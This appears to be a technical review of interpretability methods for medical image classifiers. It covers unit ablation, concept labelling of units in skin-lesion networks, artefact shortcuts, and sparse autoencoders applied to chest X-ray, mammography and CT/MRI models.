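Silencing units one at a time can make each seem unimportant, even when the classifier needs at least one of them. Suppose a classifier labels a nodule malignant when the outputs of two units add up to more than 2, and both units output 3 for spiculated nodules and 0 for smooth ones. Silencing either unit leaves a total of 3 for a spiculated nodule, so the diagnosis stays the same. Silencing both reduces the total to 0, so the classifier misses every spiculated nodule.

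Channels in real networks can carry a great deal of overlapping information. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) reports that ConvNeXt-Base, a recent convolutional network, reached 87.50% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 90% of its channels removed, compared with 88.23% before. The researchers retrained the final layer of weights after each removal, so the result shows that the remaining channels held enough information for this accuracy, but doesn't show that the original classifier would have performed as well without the others.

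A null result in chest X-ray classifiers shows how hard redundancy is to diagnose. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies transformers, which combine information from different parts of an image through components called attention heads. After the researchers painted over annotations on 200 X-rays, one head attended less to the corners in 158 of them. But removing that head from two classifiers did not have a detectably different effect on images with suspect annotations than on normal ones (p = 0.340 and 0.435). The researchers attribute this to redundancy, but the classifiers might instead not have used the head's response to annotations. Simultaneously removing all the heads that respond to annotations would help decide between these explanations.

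### An unnatural value can invent one

Silencing can also exaggerate a unit's role. Suppose a unit outputs 10 for spiculated nodules and 8 for smooth ones, and the classifier diagnoses cancer when the total from this unit and the others exceeds 9. For one spiculated nodule, the other units contribute 3, so the total is 13.

| Value given to the unit | Total | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (unchanged) | 13 | malignant |
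| 9 (mean of the two outputs) | 12 | malignant |
| 0 | 3 | benign |

The difference between the two outlines accounts for only 2 points, but setting the unit to zero removes 10 points. The wrong diagnosis therefore comes mainly from losing a large constant that the rest of the network was adjusted to, rather than from losing information about shape.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which concerns language models, gives a way to measure this. It places the midpoint between a unit's two normal values at 0 on a scale, and the values themselves at +1 and −1. For the unit above, an output of 9 is at 0, spiculated nodules are at +1 and smooth ones are at −1. An output of zero is at −9, nine times as far from the midpoint as either kind of nodule. Zero is neutral only if it is the midpoint, which is rare for specialised units in the models studied.

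*The Hydra Effect* (2023), another study of language models, describes resample ablation as probably the most principled choice because every replacement value occurs naturally. For a group of units, taking all the values from the same donor image would also preserve the combinations in which those values normally occur.

Replacing a channel's activity with its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using mean maps in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The mean may do more damage because many channels are inactive over most of an image, so a mean map adds faint activity where there would normally be none. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with means to address this uncertainty, whereas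 Ngan and colleagues used only zeros.

### Groups that nobody has named

Researchers can also group units by their behaviour in the network instead of by anatomical labels. In 2020, Meyes and colleagues looked for groups of units that are active together and groups of units whose removal affects accuracy similarly. They drew a map for each of their three small networks, placing units close together if they responded similarly to 9,984 test images. They then coloured the units by activation, by selectivity for a class and by the effect of removing them.

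The coloured clusters didn't coincide. Units that were most selective for trousers, for example, weren't necessarily the ones most active for a picture of trousers. But Meyes and colleagues compared the maps by eye and gave no figure for the overlap, so it's unclear how much the groups differed. Removing some units improved accuracy for one class of clothing.

The measure of how specifically a removal affects one class can also become very large when accuracy changes have opposite signs and similar sizes. It is the largest accuracy change minus the average change for the other classes, divided by the sum of those two changes. If one class changes by 2 points and the others by an average of −1.9, the result is 3.9/0.1, or 39. The map's colours are scaled to the largest value, so a single value like this would make most other units look pale.

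They also removed a random half of a layer's units, 100 times. In the network for handwritten digits, classification worsened most for 7s and least for 3s, although the two were equally easy to separate in the original images. In one removal from the network for Japanese characters, accuracy fell by 30.9 points for one class and by 0.4 for another. Removing a random group can therefore harm some classes much more than others, so a large loss for a single class isn't enough to show that a group specialises in it.

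Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, added the missing comparison with random groups. They grouped units that were connected by strong weights or whose activations rose and fell together. For each group, they drew 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They called a group important if removing it lowered accuracy more than removing the random groups did, and coherent if its units seemed to respond to related things.

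In a VGG-16 trained on ordinary photographs, silencing groups of units based on weights did roughly 50% more damage on average than silencing random groups. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, silencing weight-based groups did only about half as much damage on average as silencing random ones, although more of the weight-based groups were highly important than would be expected from random groups. Dividing up a network can therefore reveal a few important groups even when most are unimportant.

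Hod and colleagues measured coherence in two ways. They tested whether removing a group hurt some classes much more than others, and on average the groups scored lower than random ones. They also generated an image to activate the whole group, and on this measure the groups often scored higher. They concluded that the groups shared features of the image but not classes. This is encouraging for the idea that groups specialise for properties such as shape or location, which aren't classes either. But some groups were selected because their units are active together, so it's hardly surprising that a single image can activate all their units. The groups based on weights avoid this problem, and in the VGG-16 for ordinary photographs they still scored slightly higher than random groups.

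### Are selective units more important?

If selective units mattered most to a network, finding them would be a short cut to finding what it uses. Morcos and colleagues tested this with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean for the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean for the other classes)

A unit that averages 6 for malignant nodules and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. The researchers removed units one at a time and calculated the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. The correlation was 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for CIFAR-10, where more selective units tended to be less important. Early layers produced most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. They suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful.

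Zhou and colleagues replied that overall accuracy was the wrong measure, as their "bed" unit illustrates. For over half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the same network, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing more selective units tended to do more damage to specific classes. Removing the five units that most affected a class lowered its accuracy by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random sets had a negligible effect. Because the researchers selected those units for the damage their removal did, removing them was bound to do more damage than removing random ones. Removing random mixtures of units was a better control, and it did less damage to individual classes than removing the units themselves.

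Both results can be true, but they don't show whether networks need selective units. Leavitt and Morcos tested this with their penalty on selectivity. In a ResNet-18 trained on 200 classes of small photographs, the penalty raised accuracy by more than 2%, while encouraging selectivity lowered it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring".

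Morcos and colleagues didn't test selectivity for properties of the image. However, Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 experiment by Ukita in which removing units selective for the orientation of edges did more damage than removing less selective ones. Orientation is much closer to shape than a class such as "bedroom" is, but an edge detector is still very different from a unit that detects spiculation. None of these experiments silenced units chosen for a lesion's shape.

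Recent evidence is still divided. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) examines an audio network. Silencing neurons specific to certain musical genres or emotions in speech reduced accuracy for those classes, while silencing random neurons had no effect.

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, found the opposite in a transformer that reconstructs hidden parts of radar images. They identified 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise that makes reconstruction worse. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those for a clean image, rather than silencing the neurons. The reconstruction became slightly worse, though it should have improved if these neurons were responsible for the damage. Doing the same to 64 other neurons, chosen for their estimated effect on the output, recovered 44.1% of the lost quality in new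 scenes.

Singh and Krishna also used stronger controls than most of the medical studies. Three random sets of 64 neurons recovered between 0.2% and 5.1%. When the researchers gave the chosen neurons activations from a different clean scene, with changes of the same size, the reconstruction got worse, so the size of the change alone didn't explain the benefit. Setting the 64 chosen neurons to their mean values on clean images lowered the correlation between the reconstruction and the true scene by 0.042. Six control sets, matched for layer and size of change, lowered it by at most 0.0018.

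## Skin lesions: units for diagnostic signs and units for artefacts

Ablation can show that a classifier relies on a unit, but not whether it should. The unit might respond to something medically irrelevant, such as a ruler in the photograph. Skin images are useful for studying this problem because dermatologists have agreed on visible signs of melanoma, and many of the photographs also contain rulers, ink, plasters or hair.

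The best-known list of diagnostic signs is the ABCDE rule. *Investigating the ABCDE Rule in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bolelli, Lumetti and colleagues, 2025) lists the signs as asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, a diameter above 6 mm and evolution over time. None of them concerns location. Border irregularity concerns shape, as does asymmetry when it means a lopsided outline, though asymmetry can also mean uneven colour or structure.

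### Searching units by text

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, looked for these signs in a VGG-16 they had trained to separate melanoma from other skin lesions. The training images came from ISIC 2019, a public collection of images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Their method, SemanticLens, maps each of the 512 units in the penultimate layer to a position in the shared image-text space of a CLIP model trained on skin lesions.

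For each unit, the method finds the 20 test images that activate it most. It then works backwards from the activation to the pixels and crops away areas that contributed less than 1% as much as the most important pixel. The CLIP model turns each crop into a vector, and the average of the 20 vectors, ϑ, represents the unit. Its match with a phrase is

alignment = cos(ϑ, phrase) − cos(ϑ, empty phrase)

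where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If a unit has a similarity of 0.31 with "irregular border", 0.29 with "ruler" and 0.27 with the empty phrase, its alignments are 0.04 and 0.02, and it gets the label "irregular border". A researcher can also search in the other direction, by typing "ruler" and ranking all the units.

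Averaging can hide whether a unit responds to two features separately or together. If "irregular border" and "ruler" lie along perpendicular axes, a polysemantic unit with ten images of ragged lesions and ten of rulers has an average halfway between the axes, with a similarity of 0.71 to each. A unit whose 20 images all show a ragged lesion beside a ruler could have the same average. Dreyer and colleagues offer a separate measure that can tell these units apart by splitting each unit's images into two clusters and comparing the clusters.

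The method also estimates how much each unit contributes to a class score. For the melanoma network, Dreyer and colleagues measured each unit's importance by its highest contribution on any test image, so a unit that mattered for one unusual patient could look as important as one that mattered for hundreds.

### Turning the signs into phrases

To compare units with the ABCDE rule, the team had to put each sign into words. The table shows how many phrases they listed for each sign and for artefacts.

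| Group | Phrases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 16 | "asymmetric lesion", "irregular pigment network", "ulcer" |
| Border | 14 | "jagged border", "indistinct border" |
| Colour | 24 | "blue-white veil", "shades of brown" |
| Diameter | 8 | "larger than 6mm", "large patch" |
| Evolving | 10 | "growing", "crusty surface" |
| Artefacts | 24 | "ruler", "hairs", "red skin", "colorful patch" |

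Some of these phrases describe their signs poorly. An ulcer needn't be asymmetrical, and one photograph can't show that a lesion is growing. Unlike "jagged border", which describes shape, "indistinct border" describes sharpness, so a unit that responds to blurred photographs could count as a border unit. "Shades of brown" fits most harmless moles. A unit that responds to large plasters might match "large patch", a sign of melanoma, or "colorful patch", an artefact, depending on small differences between the text vectors.

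Diameter is the hardest sign to check. Bolelli and colleagues point out that dermatoscope images come at several scales, which aren't always recorded, and that few contain a ruler. Without one, a network can't measure whether a lesion is wider than 6 mm, so a unit labelled "large lesion" probably responds to the share of the picture the lesion fills. A ruler could in principle supply the missing scale, but the unit would have a sound clinical basis only if it compared the lesion with the ruler's markings rather than responding to the ruler's mere presence.

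### Rulers, plasters and red skin

Dreyer and colleagues found units that matched two signs of melanoma, "blue-white veil" and "irregular streaks", and units that matched "regular border", a sign of a harmless lesion. They also found units that matched a measurement scale bar (unit 403), a blue plaster (unit 508) and red skin (unit 272). The plaster and red-skin units contributed strongly to the score for "other", and the scale-bar unit contributed slightly more to "melanoma".

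The network probably learned these associations from the image collection. None of the test images with plasters or red skin showed a melanoma, so treating a plaster as evidence against melanoma would never have caused a mistake on them. But it could make the network miss a melanoma in a patient with a plaster near the lesion. Rulers may point towards melanoma because doctors are more likely to measure a lesion that worries them.

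Artefacts can seriously impair a classifier's performance. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which ink markings on the skin lowered a certified network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared, from 84.1% to 45.8%. False alarms would rise from about 16 to 54 in every 100 harmless lesions.

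A readable artefact label can still be wrong. According to *CAMEO* (2026), many images in HAM10000, another skin collection, have a bright ruler in the upper right corner. If a unit in a network trained on them responded to anything bright in that corner, its top images would contain rulers and it would be labelled "ruler", although it encoded brightness and location. Pasting the ruler into another corner would test the label, because a unit that encoded rulers would still respond. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) describes a suitable kind of image, made by electronically superimposing rulers on photographs that had none.

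### Removing the units and retraining the network

Dreyer and colleagues then tried to correct the network in two ways. They removed the 40 units with artefact labels, about 8% of the layer, without retraining. Separately, they retrained the network after discarding training images with artefacts and pasting artificial artefacts at random onto the rest, so that a plaster or ruler no longer predicted the diagnosis.

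Both corrections improved accuracy on images without artefacts, but the rise that Dreyer and colleagues cite for melanoma is small, from 71.4% to 72.8%. If the 2,533 test images had the same share of melanomas as the whole collection (17.8%), there were about 450, and the gain amounts to about six lesions. The researchers don't compare this gain with the effect of removing 40 random units.

The more important test was whether artefacts still affected the diagnosis. The team cut rulers and plasters out of real images and overlaid them on clean ones, and gave other images a red tint. Removing the 40 units helped only slightly. With the tint, the pruned network's accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to artefacts.

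All the image information that affects the network's output passes through this layer, so some of the remaining 472 units must have responded to the tint. They may have had other labels because the 20 images that activated each of them most strongly showed something else. An audit that labels each unit by its strongest response can therefore miss many weaker responses that together change the diagnosis.

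The tint has a further problem. It mixes every pixel with a fixed pinkish red:

new red value = 0.7 × old red value + 0.3 × 231

with 128 and 151 in place of 231 for green and blue. A dark lesion with a red value of 60 goes to 111, and pale skin with a value of 220 goes to 223. The tint reddens the lesion as well as the skin and cuts the contrast between them by 30%. This could explain an odd result. The red-skin unit contributed to "other", but the tint made the network mistake other lesions for melanoma. Colour within a lesion is a diagnostic sign, so the remaining units may have responded to the altered lesion. Tinting only the surrounding skin would test sensitivity to red skin more directly.

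The retrained network also had an advantage because its training images contained pasted artefacts, as did the images in the ruler and plaster tests. Photographs of the same lesion with and without a real plaster would be a harder test.

### The case for auditing every unit

Dreyer and colleagues contrast neural networks with aeroplanes, whose engineers know what each part is for. They argue that tests for particular concepts find only what the researcher thought to look for. If every unit is labelled, a person can inspect the ones that match no phrase. Using this method on a network for ordinary photographs, they found that units for palm trees and watermarks contributed to the class "ox".

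Their other argument is that researchers can trace each unit back to the images that activate it. The skin study supports this best, since the team found the images to discard by looking through those that strongly activated the artefact units. A label doesn't have to be exactly right for this purpose. The label "blue plaster" is useful if it helps a researcher find photographs with blue plasters, even if the unit also responds to other blue things.

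The label would have to be much more reliable to support a claim that the network uses the border as a dermatologist would, and its reliability depends on the text model. *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (2024) describes training the skin-lesion CLIP on 56,590 ISIC images with reports written by GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that can describe pictures. "Irregular border" therefore reflects how GPT-4V used those words, which may differ from how dermatologists use them. The CLIP's developers also suspected that the model might learn shortcuts during training, such as telling patients apart instead of diseases.

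The classifier and the labeller both learned from ISIC images. This is less circular than using Mammo-CLIP to name its own units, but the two models could make the same mistakes. If ragged lesions in the archive tend to be dark, GPT-4V might describe dark lesions as ragged, and the CLIP model might then give the label "irregular border" to a unit that responds to darkness.

The labels were imperfect even for ordinary photographs, where CLIP models are strongest. Dreyer and colleagues scored the labels from SemanticLens at 0.542 with its best settings, and those from CLIP-Dissect, the method that Salahuddin and colleagues adapted for mammograms, at 0.588. They also suspected that units in VGG networks are harder to interpret than those in ResNets. They trained the skin network with a penalty that keeps most activations low, which made units clearer in their other experiments, so units in an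 ordinary VGG-16 might be even harder to label.

### What accompanies an irregular border

Units that respond to borders are easy to find. *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Networks to Improve Decision Support for Skin Lesion Classification* (2018) shows one channel that is active along the bottom border of lesions and another along the left border, and describes them as specialising in the border's location. A simpler explanation is that they respond to changes in brightness, because moles are darker than skin. A kernel that responds wherever a dark area lies above a light one will mark the bottom edge of any mole, even a perfectly round one, so such a channel needn't encode the lesion's location or its irregularity.

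A unit labelled "irregular border" poses the opposite problem, because its top images may all have ragged borders while the unit responds to something else. Melanomas often have several colours as well as a ragged border, and they may be larger than other lesions or photographed beside a ruler more often. The table gives the activations of three invented units as a researcher edits one property of an image at a time. All three have an activation of 8 for the original image, which shows a ragged, multicoloured lesion beside a ruler.

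| What the unit responds to | Original | Border smoothed | Colours evened out | Ruler removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ragged outline | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Several colours | 8 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Ruler | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The edits can distinguish these units where the original image can't, provided that each edit changes only what it is supposed to change. Smoothing a border while keeping the lesion's area constant turns some lesion pixels into skin and some skin pixels into lesion, and it can leave visible seams. A good control would repaint the same number of pixels elsewhere along the edge without changing the outline. The researcher should also make smooth borders ragged, since the activation of a unit that responds to editing damage would change in the same direction whether the border was smoothed or roughened.

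Several dermatologists should then rate the border in the original and edited images, without seeing the unit's activation, its label or the diagnosis. They should also rate colour and symmetry, to check that these haven't changed. More than one rater is needed because even an experienced dermatologist can't serve as an absolute reference for where a lesion's border lies, according to evidence cited in *An Improved Objective Evaluation Measure for Border Detection in Dermoscopy Images* (Celebi, 2010). *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) also notes that doctors often disagree when identifying diagnostic signs.

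Disagreement limits how well any unit can appear to perform. If two dermatologists' ratings have a correlation of 0.5 and their errors are independent, even a perfect border detector would have a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71, with one of them. Averaging five such raters raises the reliability of the ratings to

5 × 0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.83

and the ceiling to √0.83, or 0.91. A unit with a correlation of 0.6 could therefore be close to the limit with one rater but well below it with five.

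### Hiding the signs, and changing hospital

Bolelli and colleagues tested how much melanoma classifiers depend on each diagnostic sign. They altered nearly 58,000 ISIC images to hide one sign at a time, then trained and tested new networks on each version. They hid asymmetry by reflecting one quarter of the image into the other three, and hid the border by covering it with a thick black line. They removed differences in apparent size by making every lesion fill 80% of the frame. The table gives the AUC for melanoma.

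| Images | EfficientNet-B3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| Made symmetrical | 0.945 | 0.919 |
| Border covered | 0.961 | 0.946 |
| Greyscale | 0.956 | 0.942 |
| Lesions all the same size | 0.972 | 0.955 |
| Black-and-white silhouette only | 0.802 | 0.850 |

The silhouettes show that a lesion's outline, size and position in the frame together carry a good deal of diagnostic information. But covering the border hardly reduced the AUC, so a network can do well without it. This doesn't show that the original networks made no use of the border, because each new network could learn to use other signs. The larger drop for symmetrical images is also ambiguous, because the reflection discards three quarters of the lesion.

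Bolelli and colleagues concluded that their results don't support claims that networks exploit biases in the ISIC images. Their edits are weak evidence for this, because most of the edits left rulers and ink in place. In earlier work that they cite, a classifier reached an AUC of 0.774 with the whole lesion hidden behind a black box, so something outside the lesion must have been informative.

They also tested EfficientNet-B3 on images from a hospital in Modena, Italy, of which only 7% contain rulers, 1.9% contain ink and none contain coloured patches. Its AUC fell from 0.967 on ISIC images to 0.798 on the Modena images. The lack of familiar artefacts could account for part of the drop, but so could different cameras, patients and kinds of harmless lesion. Comparing a single unit's responses across the two collections would give more specific evidence. If a unit labelled "irregular border"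 tracked dermatologists' ratings in the ISIC images but not in the Modena images, it would probably be responding to something that accompanied irregular borders only in the ISIC archive.

### Editing one sign at a time

Rahman and colleagues edited signs without retraining the classifiers they were testing. They built a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, and controlled it with seven numbers, one for each sign on the 7-point checklist, another list for dermatologists. Raising one number from 0 to 1, while keeping the other six and the starting noise fixed, was meant to add the corresponding sign without otherwise changing the lesion.

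Measurements from a separately trained network showed that the edits had large unintended effects. Raising "pigmentation" increased the network's pigmentation score by 3.2 standard deviations and its blue-white veil score by 7.2.

The edits nevertheless gave a different result from correlation. In a regression on all seven signs and colour, the scores of six melanoma classifiers on real images depended most on blood-vessel patterns. In the edited images, raising the blood-vessel number changed the melanoma score by only 0.29 on average, while raising pigmentation changed it by 2.77. Rahman and colleagues found that the blood-vessel edit also weakened other signs, which hid part of the classifiers' response to vessels, and neither the regression nor the edits alone correctly measure that response.

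They also tested the method on classifiers trained to detect one known sign. Their first classifier for the blue-white veil failed the test, for a reason that also applies to unit labels. The veil was so rare that the "high-veil" and "low-veil" training images differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels. Raising the blood-vessel or pigmentation number increased this classifier's score by 4.9, compared with 1.2 for the veil number, so it had apparently learned mostly about signs other than the veil. When the researchers matched the training images on the other six signs, the edits identified the intended sign for all 16 new classifiers, which covered four signs. As a baseline, they trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, and these gave significant positive responses in 13% of tests.

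The same design could test a unit by recording its activation instead of the melanoma score. It couldn't yet test a unit labelled "irregular border", because the checklist's seven signs don't include the lesion's outline. The generated images were also only 128 pixels wide, and no dermatologist rated them.

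## Sparse features as an alternative to single neurons

Labelling a unit assumes that it responds to one thing. Unit 3353 in the lung-nodule experiments matched both diameter and cavitation, and the skin network stayed sensitive to red skin after Dreyer and colleagues removed all 40 of its artefact units. If a network spreads each property over many units, a single unit may be the wrong thing to label. Several recent studies instead label patterns of activation across a whole layer.

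### Three properties in two units

A layer can store more properties than it has units. The table shows an invented layer with two units in a brain-tumour classifier.

| Tumour | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | 4 | 1 |
| Ragged | 1 | 4 |
| Cystic | 3 | 3 |
| Deep and ragged | 5 | 5 |

Both units respond to all three properties, so both are polysemantic, and no single property describes either one. But if a tumour has only one of these properties, comparing the two units shows which. Unit 1 is higher for deep tumours, unit 2 is higher for ragged ones, and the two are equal for cystic ones. Researchers call this superposition. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) describes it as the hypothesis that a layer's activations are a sum of a few patterns, drawn from a collection much larger than the number of units.

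The disadvantage is interference. A tumour that is both deep and ragged gives 5 and 5, the sum of the first two rows, which looks like a strongly cystic tumour. A network can tolerate such mix-ups if the properties rarely occur together. This is likely for rulers and plasters in skin photographs, but less likely for location and shape, because every lesion has both.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

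A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the patterns that are mixed together in a layer's activations. The researcher runs many images through the network under study and records one layer's activations, x. The researcher then trains the autoencoder, a second network, to reproduce x in two steps.

The encoder calculates the strength, z, of each of a large number of features. Each strength is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant, with negative results replaced by zero. The decoder gives each feature a fixed pattern, d, with one number for every unit in the layer, and adds the patterns up in proportion to their strengths:

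reconstruction = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + constant

Training adjusts the weights, patterns and constants to minimise

loss = sum of squared differences between x and its reconstruction + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first part rewards accurate reconstruction. The second part penalises every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each image with only a few, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of each pattern at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by making the patterns longer and the strengths smaller. Some newer versions have no penalty and keep only the strongest features.

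The penalty can lead to the wrong answer when properties overlap. Suppose an autoencoder has learned the patterns for deep, ragged and cystic tumours from the table, λ is 0.1, and a deep, ragged tumour produces activations of 5 and 5. The autoencoder can reproduce these activations exactly by giving "deep" and "ragged" a strength of 4.12 each, for a penalty of 0.82, or by giving "cystic" a strength of 7.07, for a penalty of 0.71. The loss is therefore lower with "cystic".

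Properties that always occur together cause a more basic problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two such features. If every deep tumour in an archive is ragged and every ragged one is deep, a single "deep and ragged" feature would reproduce the activations as well as two separate features, with a lower sparsity penalty. Separating the two properties therefore requires tumours that have one without the other, whether researchers use sparse autoencoders or study single units.

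### MedSAE and chest X-rays

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to MedCLIP, a model that links chest X-rays to written reports, in a version whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. The encoder represents each X-ray with 512 numbers, the original units, which the autoencoder converted into 8,192 features. On average, about 16 features were active for each X-ray, and the reconstruction accounted for 98% of the variation in the original numbers. About 30% of the features were never active.

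To measure whether a feature served a single concept, the researchers correlated its activation with each label in a set of X-rays, such as effusion or an enlarged heart. Ignoring signs, they divided each correlation by the total to get shares, p, that add up to 1. The score is the entropy of these shares:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

The score is 0 for a feature that correlates with only one label and rises as the correlations spread out. The average was 2.25 for the sparse features and 2.38 for the original units. Those values correspond to correlations spread evenly over 4.8 and 5.2 labels, so the improvement was small.

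Ignoring the signs of the correlations also makes the score unreliable. Suppose every X-ray has exactly one of 14 equally common labels. A perfect effusion detector has a correlation of 1 with effusion and −1/13 with each of the other labels, so its entropy is 2.85. A feature that outputs 2 for effusion, 0 for normal X-rays and 1 for everything else has an entropy of only 1, so it looks more specialised even though it responds to every disease. Real X-rays can have several labels, which changes the numbers, but low entropy still doesn't guarantee that a feature represents only one concept.

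To name each feature, MedGemma, a medical model that reads both images and text, received the 15 X-rays that activated the feature most and 15 from the middle of its activation range, then described what they shared. Including the second group makes the descriptions more reliable than using the top images alone. MedGemma then received each description with randomly selected X-rays, 30 that activated the feature and 30 that didn't, and judged which ones matched. Accuracy, which would be 50% by guessing, reached at least 70% for 21 different descriptions of sparse features, compared with two for the original units.

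However, there were 16 times as many sparse features as original units. If the researchers tested every feature that was ever active, the success rate was 0.37% for sparse features (21 of about 5,700) and 0.39% for original units (two of 512). They removed duplicate descriptions, so the share of successful sparse features may be higher, and their plot of all the accuracies shows proportionally more sparse features at the high end. Luck could also account for some of the 21, since random guesses on 60 images reach 70% accuracy about once in 750 attempts, or about eight times in 5,700. The best feature reached 82%, well above what luck would be expected to produce in that many attempts.

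Seven of the 21 descriptions mention the left or right side, but always together with a finding, as in "right-sided pleural effusion with loculations" (fluid trapped in pockets). The test didn't establish that the side belongs in the description. The X-rays that didn't activate the feature were chosen at random, so MedGemma could have scored well just by recognising effusions. Comparing right-sided with left-sided effusions would have shown whether the feature depends on the side.

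Renzulli and colleagues also tested whether MedCLIP's output behaves like a sum, as superposition requires. They placed two X-rays in opposite corners of a blank image. A weighted sum of the outputs for the separate X-rays closely matched the output for the combined image, with a cosine similarity of 0.97. But a ResNet averages its feature maps over all positions near the end, so the output for the combined image would probably be close to an average of the two separate outputs regardless of how the network stored properties.

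### Switching off features in mammography models

Two studies of mammograms tested whether a model's output depends on its sparse features. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka analysed the image encoder of Mammo-CLIP, an EfficientNet-B5 convolutional network. The encoder's last layer has 2,048 channels. A sparse autoencoder converted the channel values at each position into 16,384 features, so a researcher can map where each feature is active.

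Nakka ranked the features by their mean activation, separately for images with and without a finding. In several cases, keeping only the top ten from each ranking and setting the rest to zero restored nearly all of the classifier's AUC. Setting more than the top ten to zero made the AUC fall sharply. This suggests that a few features carry most of the information the classifier needs. But ranking by mean activation selects features with large outputs, and Nakka reports no comparison with other, equally active features.

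Some of the top ten features marked the right place. Nakka drew boxes around each feature's most active areas and compared them with radiologists' boxes, counting a match when the overlap (IoU) reached 0.25. The best average precision for any single feature rose from 0.085 to 0.278 for suspicious calcifications, and from 0.053 to 0.316 for masses, after further training on the finding in question. Even then, several of the top ten scored at or near zero. Nakka describes the mass features as poorly aligned with the radiologists' boxes, based on example images, but their average score is higher than that of the calcification features (0.17 against 0.11).

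Feature 15699 was active over the background in mammograms both with and without suspicious calcifications. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on irrelevant features. But a feature that is equally active in both groups adds the same amount to each group's scores, so it can't by itself help the classifier tell them apart. Setting only feature 15699 to zero would show whether the classifier needs it.

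Ghosh, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Mammo-FM*, used sparse features to explain predictions of breast cancer risk. Their image encoder is also an EfficientNet-B5, and a small transformer combines its output for the four standard views. They estimated each feature's Shapley value, which is the average change in predicted risk when the feature is switched on, by switching on all the features in 100 random orders. The average includes cases where similar features are already on and cases where they aren't, which reduces the redundancy problem that affects ablating one unit at a time.

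They then set a high-ranking feature to zero and recalculated how well the image matched each sentence of the patient's report. They used the sentence whose match fell most as the feature's description. In one example, the feature was active over a mass in the left breast, and the chosen sentence recommended further imaging of a mass in the left breast.

One sentence will always show the largest fall, even if the feature is irrelevant, and a short report has few other sentences to choose from. The sentence in the example also combines a finding with a side. Ghosh and colleagues flipped their mammograms into a consistent orientation, which may have removed the main sign of which breast an image showed. Repeating the test with "left" changed to "right" would show whether the feature was related to the side.

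### Ten features from a general-purpose model

Foundation models are large networks trained for general use rather than for one diagnosis. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) studied two of them: BiomedParse, built for medical images, and DINOv3, a transformer for images of all kinds. They used 909,873 slices from 1,844 CT and MRI scans and tried 32 autoencoder settings for each model.

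The reconstructions had an R² of up to 0.941 for BiomedParse and 0.841 for DINOv3. When the researchers used only ten features to identify the anatomy in each slice, they kept 87.8% of BiomedParse's original AUC and 82.4% of DINOv3's. These percentages overstate how much performance was kept, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. BiomedParse's AUC fell from 0.907 to about 0.80. Counting only the AUC above 0.5, ten features kept about 73% of BiomedParse's performance and 61% of DINOv3's.

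MedGemma described 100 features each from BiomedParse and DINOv3, using images that strongly activated each feature and details such as the type of scan. A separate run of MedGemma received the same images and ranked five descriptions, four of which belonged to other features. It ranked the correct description first for 70 of the BiomedParse features and 83 of the DINOv3 features, while guessing would get about 20 right for each model.

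Wesp and colleagues chose the 100 features whose top images most consistently showed the same organs, so these features weren't typical. The wrong descriptions came from randomly selected features, so picking the right one may often have been as easy as telling a head MRI from an abdominal CT. The judge also saw only images that activated the feature, so the test couldn't reveal whether a description fitted many images that didn't. When the researchers searched for abdominal CT slices by matching a written request to these descriptions, the search using BiomedParse features returned chest images.

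*CXR-LanIC* calculates its sparse features from the radiologist's report as well as the X-ray, so a feature could respond to the words "enlarged heart" rather than to an enlarged heart in the image. The study also leaves two tasks for future work, naming its final set of 5,000 features and having radiologists check the explanations.

### Location and shape among the sparse features

The table shows what each study found that comes closest to a feature for location or shape.

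| Study | Model | Type of network | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renzulli and colleagues | MedCLIP-ResNet | convolutional | effusion on the right side |
| Nakka | Mammo-CLIP | convolutional | features active over masses or calcifications |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Mammo-FM | convolutional, then a transformer | a feature active over a mass in the left breast |
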